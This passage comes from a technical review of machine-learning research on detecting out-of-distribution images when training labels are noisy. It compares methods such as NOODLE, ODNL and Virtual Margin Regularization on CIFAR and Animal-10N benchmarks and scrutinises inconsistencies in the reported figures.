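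These figures conflict with the paper's claim that noise-robust methods are "largely ineffective" for OOD detection when applied directly. The claim fits the Co-teaching results, but CM, VolMinNet and GCE all clearly beat ordinary training at every noise rate. Although a corrected loss acts on the predictions, it also affects the features through training, which helps KNN.

The experiments don't test the residual penalty with an ordinary loss, so they can't show what the decomposition achieves on its own. They also don't test projecting the features of an ordinary, already trained network onto a low-rank subspace before scoring, which would need no retraining.

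### Human labels are harder to correct

The next table gives average FPR95 for CIFAR-10 with its original labels and with two sets of human labels, for CIFAR-100N (the fine classes with 40% wrong human labels), and for Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs in ten classes with labels from human annotators:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
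| Ordinary | 21.1% | 23.9% | 32.5% | 43.2% | 70.4% |
| CM | 18.3% | 21.2% | 36.3% | 49.5% | 33.5% |
| Co-teaching | 81.9% | 78.0% | 82.1% | 81.7% | 68.5% |
| DivideMix | 40.8% | 65.8% | 39.3% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| NOODLE | 14.4% | 17.8% | 27.9% | 36.5% | 25.3% |

With 40% wrong human labels, CM alone did worse than ordinary training on both CIFAR datasets. This is probably because CM describes the confusions for each class with a single row of a table. That is exactly right for uniform noise, but human annotators mostly mislabel the cats that look like dogs, and one row can't describe both those cats and the obvious ones. With 100 classes the table also has 10,000 entries, which Al Azad and Ibrahim suggest makes it hard to estimate.

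On Animal-10N the corrected loss seems to halve FPR95, but the baseline may be unusually poor. SNN, a relative of KNN that trains the network to rely on the most relevant features for each class, reached an FPR95 of 31.4% there without correcting for wrong labels, slightly better than CM.

NOODLE has the lowest average in every column, but it does not have the lowest rate on every OOD set. On CIFAR-100N, it accepted 1.8% of the LSUN scenes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary training with KNN. But it accepted 44.7% of the house numbers, compared with 11.1% for ordinary training with KNN. On Places365, both methods accepted about nine in ten images.

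### Checking the claimed gains

Al Azad and Ibrahim state NOODLE's lead over the best competing method as a percentage of that method's FPR95. In percentage points the gains are much smaller:

| Test | Best competitor | NOODLE | Stated gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform noise | 31.3% (CM) | 27.3% | 12.5% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human noise | 30.9% (SNN) | 27.9% | 9.5% | 2.9 |
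| Animal-10N | 29.3% (VolMinNet) | 25.3% | about 14% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 43.2% (SNN) | 36.5% | about 15% | 6.6 |

NOODLE's figures also come from its best variant on each dataset, which was CM with KNN on CIFAR-10N and SCE with Mahalanobis on CIFAR-100N. SCE with KNN but without the decomposition had an FPR95 of 46.1% on CIFAR-100N. Some of the ten-point difference between this and NOODLE may come from switching the detector to Mahalanobis. A user without OOD test images wouldn't know which variant to pick.

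The paper reports no error bars and mentions no repeated runs. CIFAR-10N gives a rough idea of how much the results might vary, because it has three sets of labels from single annotators, each with about 17% wrong. Ordinary training with KNN had an FPR95 of 35.5%, 32.0% and 27.3% on the three sets. This eight-point spread is larger than any of the gains in the table. But NOODLE beat CM in all eleven settings tested, which would be surprising if the decomposition did nothing, even allowing for the choice of the best variant.

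Two of the methods compared with NOODLE, CIDER and SSD+, train features that suit distance-based detection, but both performed poorly. On clean CIFAR-10 their AUROCs were 48.6% and 48.4%, slightly below chance, although their networks classified 94% of the test images correctly. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Al Azad, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reported 78.1% and 75.8% for the same two methods on clean CIFAR-10. Al Azad and Ibrahim note that they replaced the usual ResNet-18 with a DenseNet for the NOODLE comparison and that the two methods may need more tuning. With only 9% wrong labels, classification accuracy was 25% for CIDER and 19% for SSD+, so the training itself had failed.

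DivideMix also looks undertrained. Its network classified only 81.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly with clean labels, whereas *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) got 94.6% from DivideMix with half of the labels wrong. The poor detection in the tables above is therefore weak evidence against the method, though the same paper found that noise-robust training can raise accuracy while detection stays poor.

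The main tables and the supplement report different results for two competitors. For plain Mahalanobis on clean CIFAR-10, the main table has an FPR95 of 47.2% and the supplement 19.0%. The higher figure matches the one in the group's earlier paper to two decimals. For 40% human noise, the main table has 53.6% and the supplement 31.1%. If 31.1% is right, a post-hoc detector on an ordinary network came within about three points of NOODLE without retraining. But the supplement gives plain Mahalanobis the same results on all six OOD sets for 9% and 40% wrong labels, so at least one of those rows must be a copying error.

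The other disagreement concerns SCE with 40% human noise, which has 34.5% in the main table and 25.6% in the supplement. The supplement's figure would beat NOODLE's 27.9%, but the main table is more believable. The supplement has almost the same figures for LSUN and iSUN (12.17% and 12.14%, with equal AUROCs), while the main table's average would require about 66% on iSUN, which is consistent with SCE's 62% and 67% there under 30% and 50% uniform noise. Until someone repeats the experiments with several runs and properly tuned competitors, NOODLE's lead over a corrected loss is plausible but its size is uncertain.

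### Training on unfamiliar images with random labels

An earlier approach adds more wrong labels on purpose. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, mixed the training data with images that belong to none of the classes. Each of these extra images gets a label drawn at random from the list of classes, and a new one in every pass through the data. They call this ODNL, for open-set samples with dynamic noisy labels. The objective is

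$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}$$

where both terms are ordinary losses, one on the training images and the other on the extra images, and $\eta$ sets the balance.

Wei and colleagues attribute the benefit to the network's limited capacity. The network can't memorise the extra images' labels because they keep changing, so these images occupy capacity that would otherwise go into memorising the fixed wrong labels in the training set. They first gave the extra images fixed random labels, and found that the more of these images they added, the more slowly the network fitted the training set's wrong labels. When the extra images came from the familiar classes, random labels only made the classifier less accurate.

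ODNL should also help OOD detection. Averaged over random labels, the loss on an extra image is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k$$

where $K$ is again the number of classes. This is lowest when every class has the probability $1/K$. The network thus learns to give unfamiliar images the lowest MSP possible, which is 10% with ten classes. An older method, Outlier Exposure, uses this average directly as its loss on extra images. ODNL gives the same training signal on average, but with random variation from step to step.

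Wei and colleagues tested detection with MSP on CIFAR-10, using 300,000 assorted photographs as the extra images. They averaged FPR95 over ten OOD sets, three of them artificial noise patterns:

| Training | Accuracy, 40% uniform noise | FPR95, 40% uniform noise | FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images, 40% uniform noise | FPR95, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 30.2% |
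| Outlier Exposure | 78.1% | 24.9% | 71.1% | 4.7% |
| ODNL | 86.3% | 13.4% | 50.2% | 5.2% |

ODNL and Outlier Exposure detect OOD images about equally well when labels are clean, but ODNL is clearly better when they are noisy. With noisy labels, ODNL is also eight points more accurate, while Outlier Exposure leaves accuracy almost unchanged. ODNL's detection is probably better partly because it makes fewer errors on ID images, since MSP tends to separate misclassified ID images poorly from OOD images.

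The fall from 92.0% to 13.4% partly reflects a very weak baseline. After ordinary training, MSP had an AUROC of only 54.6%, barely above chance, whereas in the NOODLE experiments it still reached 74.4% with half of the labels wrong. Wei and colleagues trained for 200 passes and averaged accuracy over the last five, when their network had probably memorised many wrong labels. Their detection results also cover only uniform noise and a single detector, while their evidence on accuracy is broader. Over five runs on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, ODNL raised accuracy from 69.5% to 82.5%, and from 86.7% to 89.8% when combined with Co-teaching.

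The two methods were tested with different networks and noise rates, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap on Places365 is large. ODNL had an FPR95 of 24.5% with 40% uniform noise, and NOODLE had 57.5% with 30%. ODNL's extra images are ordinary photographs, so it may have learned what a scene without any familiar object looks like, even though Wei and colleagues removed the Places classes from the collection they used. NOODLE needs no extra images, whereas ODNL needs a collection that contains none of the familiar classes. That collection doesn't have to be especially large, since Wei and colleagues got comparable results with 50,000 of the 300,000 photographs. Even with all 300,000, ODNL failed to detect half of the near-OOD images from CIFAR-100.

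## High accuracy with poor detection: seven noise-robust training methods compared

Noise-robust training can restore most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels and still leave a classifier that can barely tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a May 2026 preprint by Mao, Zhou and colleagues, shows this by comparing seven training methods. On CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise, two of the methods, RRL and PSSCL, classify 74.6% and 77.0% of the test images correctly. But RRL's AUROC on near-OOD images is only 47.8%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, while PSSCL's is 77.4%.

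### What the methods do with doubtful labels

Like Co-teaching, most of the seven methods treat a high loss early in training as a sign that an image's label is wrong. Mao, Peng and Gu (2026), in *Holistic Reliability Propagation*, a related preprint from the same group, describe how six of the methods work:

- DivideMix fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses of all training images, trusts the labels of images under the lower curve, and replaces the other labels with the network's own predictions.
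- LongReMix works in two stages, because fitting the two curves often fails when most labels are wrong.
- ProMix starts from a strict selection and adds images whose confident prediction agrees with the given label.
- UNICON selects images evenly across the classes, since choosing by loss alone favours the easy ones, and adds contrastive training.
- RRL compresses the features into a low-dimensional space and uses contrastive training to keep them well organised there.
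- L2B gives each image one weight for its label and another for the network's prediction, and sets both by testing what lowers the loss on a small clean dataset.

The seventh method, PSSCL, selects images progressively and adds a contrastive loss. *GAMR* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same procedure with one addition: an image joins the trusted set only if its loss has looked clean in several consecutive passes through the data.

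All of these steps help the network choose among the listed classes, but none trains it to recognize images from outside the list.

### Similar accuracy, very different detection

Mao, Zhou and colleagues freeze each trained network and compute OOD scores from it. Their main score is energy, and they test near-OOD and far-OOD images separately. The training labels have uniform noise at rates from 20% to 90%, class-conditional noise, or natural noise, such as that in CIFAR-10N and Animal-10N. Most of the networks are a variant of ResNet-18.

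For six of the methods, the results on CIFAR-10 with 80% uniform noise are:

| Method | ID accuracy | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LongReMix | 93.8% | 62.0% |
| PSSCL | 93.7% | 87.8% |
| DivideMix | 93.2% | 77.9% |
| UNICON | 92.1% | 83.9% |
| RRL | 83.4% | 30.8% |
| L2B | 71.4% | 69.9% |

LongReMix is the most accurate method but the second worst at detecting OOD images. L2B detects them better than LongReMix, even though it misclassifies more than a quarter of the images. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and detection performance is only 0.26.

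Differences in accuracy are too small to explain these differences in AUROC, since a point of accuracy accounts for at most a point of AUROC. LongReMix and PSSCL differ by 0.1 points of accuracy and almost 26 points of AUROC. Even if all of LongReMix's mistakes scored below every OOD image, its correctly classified images would have an AUROC of only 66%. By the same calculation, RRL's correctly classified CIFAR-100 images have an AUROC of at most 64% against near-OOD images, so both methods must separate even their correctly classified images poorly from OOD images.

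This arithmetic assumes that the accuracy and the AUROC come from the same network, which is uncertain. For 14 training methods, the CIFAR-10 accuracies in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* are identical to those in *GAMR* at all four noise settings they share. The group evidently reused one set of figures, some of which may come from the methods' original papers. If the networks tested for detection were less accurate than listed, classification mistakes would account for more of the poor detection.

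On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with noisy web labels, the most accurate method is also the best detector. Across the whole comparison, the correlation between accuracy and OOD detection is about 0.71. But this figure, like the 0.95 from Vaze and colleagues, pools easy and hard settings, so it is little help in choosing between LongReMix and PSSCL for one dataset.

Most of the figures also come from single training runs, so RRL's AUROC of 30.8% could come from one bad run. The differences between methods are large, but the exact ranking of the methods could change if someone repeated the training.

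### Which familiar images look unfamiliar

Mao, Zhou and colleagues divide the ID test images into four groups by whether the classifier is right and whether its confidence is high or low. In each column of their results, the two high-confidence groups add up to half of the images, so the threshold is evidently the median confidence.

Each cell below gives a group's share of the ID images, followed by its AUROC against OOD images, rounded to the nearest ten points. The confident, correct images serve as the reference group and have no AUROC of their own:

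| ID images | CIFAR-10, 20% uniform noise | CIFAR-10, 80% uniform noise | CIFAR-100, 50% uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high confidence | 49.8% / – | 45.4% / – | 25.4% / – |
| Correct, low confidence | 46.2% / 80% | 26.1% / 60% | 7.0% / 30% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 0.2% / 90% | 4.6% / 90% | 24.6% / 50% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 3.9% / 50% | 23.9% / 50% | 43.0% / 20% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector confuses misclassified images with OOD images only when the classifier's confidence is low. It gives high scores to images misclassified with high confidence, and so accepts them as in-distribution. Mao, Zhou and colleagues call the overlap between low-confidence mistakes and OOD images "uncertainty collapse" and consider it the main weakness of noise-robust training.

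Their table supports this diagnosis better for inaccurate classifiers than for accurate ones. Each group of images lowers the overall AUROC by its share of the images multiplied by the gap between its own AUROC and 100%. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, low-confidence mistakes lower the overall AUROC by about two points and low-confidence correct images by about nine. With 80% noise, the reductions are about 12 and 10 points. So for an accurate classifier, most of the loss comes from familiar images that it classifies correctly but with below-median confidence.

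The columns also come from different training methods, so changes from left to right can't be attributed to the noise rate alone. The network in the CIFAR-100 column misclassifies two thirds of the images, which makes it far less accurate than RRL and PSSCL are supposed to be on the same dataset with the same noise.

### Fewer mistakes, but harder to recognise

A comparison within one training method gives stronger evidence that wrong labels damage the scores. Mao, Zhou and colleagues trained DivideMix on clean and on noisy labels. The AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was about 71% with clean labels and 50% with noisy ones, although the network trained on noisy labels made fewer errors.

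Misclassified images became less common but also harder to tell from OOD images, which suggests that the training changed the scores. If wrong labels harmed detection only by causing more mistakes, the remaining misclassified images would be as easy to tell from OOD images as before, and the overall AUROC would rise because there were fewer of them.

The errors that disappeared may have been the easy ones, leaving a smaller group of ambiguous images. But this could explain the whole drop only if the number of errors fell by at least 42% and all the errors that disappeared had scored above every OOD image. If the number fell by less, the scores of the remaining errors must have become worse.

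Mao, Zhou and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. If similar pictures of cats are labelled "cat", "dog" and "truck", training pulls their features in conflicting directions. The network may then stop using the details that identify a cat, and the features drift towards the regions between classes, where features of OOD images also tend to gather.

To look for this loss of detail, the researchers measured how many directions the features vary in. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

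$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th main direction. If the features vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If nearly all the variation lies along one direction, it is close to 1. On CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise, the ratio was 50 to 69 for correctly classified images, 23 to 30 for misclassified ones and 35 to 42 for OOD images.

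Misclassified images therefore resemble OOD images more than correctly classified ones by this measure. However, two groups can vary in a similar number of directions and still lie far apart, so comparing angles is more informative. Misclassified and OOD images deviate from the correctly classified ones in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.84, where 1 would mean the same direction.

The training methods also tended to misclassify the same images. This overlap was much smaller after training on clean labels, so images that are hard for any classifier can't fully explain it.

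### Repairing the scores with invented outliers

Virtual Margin Regularization (VMR) is the repair that Mao, Zhou and colleagues propose. It adds a second term to the loss of an existing training method:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{host}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VOS}}$$

The host is the existing method, mainly PSSCL in the tests. VOS stands for virtual outlier synthesis. VMR creates artificial feature vectors in regions where familiar images are rare and trains the network to give them a low energy score, without changing the detector. Unlike ODNL, it needs no real OOD images. It also doesn't require identifying the images the network misclassifies, since it uses only images the host already selects as reliable.

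The preprint on VMR leaves out the exact recipe for the outliers, but Peng and colleagues, from the same group, give one in full:

1. They compute the features of the trusted training images and record the smallest and largest value of each feature. These limits define a box.
2. They draw random points uniformly from the box.
3. They discard every point that lies within a chosen distance of a class mean, and keep the rest as virtual outliers.
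4. They train the network to give trusted images a high energy score and virtual outliers a low one.

With $S$ as the energy score and $\sigma(S) = 1/(1+e^{-S})$, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VOS}} = -\underset{\text{trusted}}{\text{mean}}\,\log \sigma(S) \;-\; \underset{\text{outliers}}{\text{mean}}\,\log\big(1-\sigma(S)\big)$$

The toy photograph of a cat had an energy score of 6.06. As a trusted image, it would contribute only 0.002 to the first mean, while a virtual outlier with the same score would contribute 6.06 to the second. Training would therefore lower the outlier's score. At a score of −2, the outlier would contribute only 0.13.

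Suppose a classifier has two features, the class means are (−2, 0) for cats and (2, 0) for dogs, and the minimum distance is 2.5. A random point at (0, 2.5) is 3.2 away from both means, so it becomes an outlier. A point at (0.2, 0), between the two classes, is only 1.8 from the dog mean and is discarded. With hundreds of features, almost any random point in the box may be far from every class mean. This could be why accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 95.9% when Peng and colleagues varied the minimum distance. It could also help explain why VMR improves far-OOD detection faster than near-OOD detection.

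How the outliers are sampled matters much more. On CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise, uniform sampling gave 97.2% accuracy, while sampling from Gaussian distributions gave 82.7%. PSSCL reached 96.4% without any outliers, so badly placed outliers can greatly reduce accuracy. Creating and scoring the outliers also made each training step about 44% slower.

### How large is the gain?

VMR raised PSSCL's far-OOD AUROC in every setting that Mao, Zhou and colleagues report. The gains ranged from 2.4 to 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise. They were larger on the human labels of CIFAR-10N, including rises of 9.7 points from 84.0% and 13.6 points from 82.6%. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points, always less than AUROC, so some of the improvement in every setting must come from better OOD scores.

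Without VMR, PSSCL detected far-OOD images better with 80% uniform noise (87.8%) than with these human labels, even though at most 40% of the human labels are wrong. With ordinary training, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had found uniform noise to be the most harmful kind. One possible reason for the difference is that random errors produce unusually high losses, which makes them easy for PSSCL to find. Human errors, such as labeling a cat as a dog because it looks like one, are harder to find this way.

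The size of the gains is uncertain, because the two preprints disagree about both the original and the repaired classifier. These are their AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

| Label noise | VMR preprint: PSSCL | VMR preprint: repaired | *GAMR*: PSSCL | *GAMR*: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 93.4% | 95.8% | 89.3% | 93.4% |
| 50% uniform | 92.3% | 95.9% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| 80% uniform | 87.8% | 91.0% | 87.4% | 90.5% |
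| 40% class-conditional | 87.5% | 93.7% | 88.0% | 91.1% |

In the top two rows, *GAMR* reports the same figures for the repaired classifier as the VMR preprint reports for the unrepaired one. A different choice of OOD images could explain different results, but not why one classifier's numbers appear under the other's name. The repaired classifiers have the same accuracy in both preprints, which suggests that they are the same networks or very similar ones. Somebody may have copied figures into the wrong row.

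Both preprints show an improvement in every row, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. But both come from the same group, so neither independently confirms the other. The VMR preprint also omits most of its ablations and its results with scores other than energy. No other group appears to have published a replication.

### Independent evidence from another kind of noise

Feng, Sebe and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Open-set Noise*, had already recommended using OOD detection alongside accuracy to evaluate noise-robust training. They studied open-set noise, where some training images belong to none of the listed classes. They proved that, under typical conditions, this noise raises classification error less than the same amount of closed-set noise, so accuracy alone may not show how open-set noise affects a network.

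In their experiments, they divided the classes of CIFAR-100 into familiar and unfamiliar ones and added unfamiliar images to the training set. These images received either random labels or the label of the most similar familiar class. With an ordinary loss and MSP as the detector, the results were:

| Share and labels of unfamiliar training images | ID accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 84.6% | 80.4% |
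| 40%, random | 71.4% | 75.4% |
| 10%, most similar class | 87.2% | 77.0% |
| 40%, most similar class | 82.9% | 66.4% |

At the 40% noise rate, the classifier trained with similar-class labels was 11.5 points more accurate than the one trained with random labels, but nine points worse at detection. A plausible reason is that a network can learn to label every fox as a dog without becoming much worse at recognising dogs, but this makes it confident about foxes. Random labels have no consistent pattern to learn, so the network's confidence in unfamiliar images stays lower. ODNL relies on the same effect.

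Feng and colleagues also tried GCE and SCE, the noise-tolerant losses that Al Azad and Ibrahim later tested. GCE had a lower AUROC than the ordinary loss in all eight settings, even though it was slightly more accurate in two of them. SCE had a lower AUROC in five. These losses weren't designed for open-set noise, so the results don't show how they affect MSP when every training image belongs to a listed class.

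### Whether feature distances avoid the problem

Using energy as the detector may make noise-robust training look worse than another detector would. In earlier experiments by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, uniform noise harmed energy most, and much of the evidence in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* comes from testing energy under uniform noise.

The experiments in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, which introduced NOODLE, mostly used KNN instead. Their average AUROCs on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise give a different impression of DivideMix:

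| Training and detector | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, energy | 79.1% | 79.9% | 71.0% |
| KNN baseline | 93.1% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| DivideMix, KNN | 86.7% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| Co-teaching, KNN | 68.7% | 56.2% | 56.4% |

DivideMix beats the KNN baseline by four points when half of the labels are wrong, but trails it by more than six when 10% are wrong. Part of the baseline's lead over energy may come from training, because Al Azad and Ibrahim say its network was trained with a supervised contrastive loss.

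DivideMix also did better with more wrong labels when the labels came from people. Its AUROC was 81.8% with 9% wrong and 91.5% with 40% wrong. One explanation is that DivideMix always divides the images into two groups by loss. If nearly all the labels are right, the group with higher losses is mostly difficult images, and the method replaces their correct labels with its own predictions. This would also fit the finding by Mao, Zhou and colleagues that DivideMix made more errors with clean labels than with noisy ones.

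The results for Co-teaching show that distance does not guarantee good detection. The geometric measurements by Mao, Zhou and colleagues also suggest that misclassified and OOD images overlap in the features themselves, so KNN might confuse them too. But a detector that uses all the features could still find differences that energy misses.

VMR and NOODLE reach similar AUROCs on human labels. PSSCL with VMR reached 96.2% and 93.7% on the two CIFAR-10N tests described above, using the energy score. NOODLE ranged from 93.8% to 96.5% on the five CIFAR-10N label sets, using KNN. The networks and probably some of the OOD images differ, so these figures can't show which method is better. NOODLE was also tested only on far-OOD images, and VMR helps less with near-OOD ones.

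Running KNN and Mahalanobis on the frozen networks from the seven-method comparison would show how much of the poor detection is specific to energy. Mao, Zhou and colleagues leave a full test of distance-based detectors to future work.
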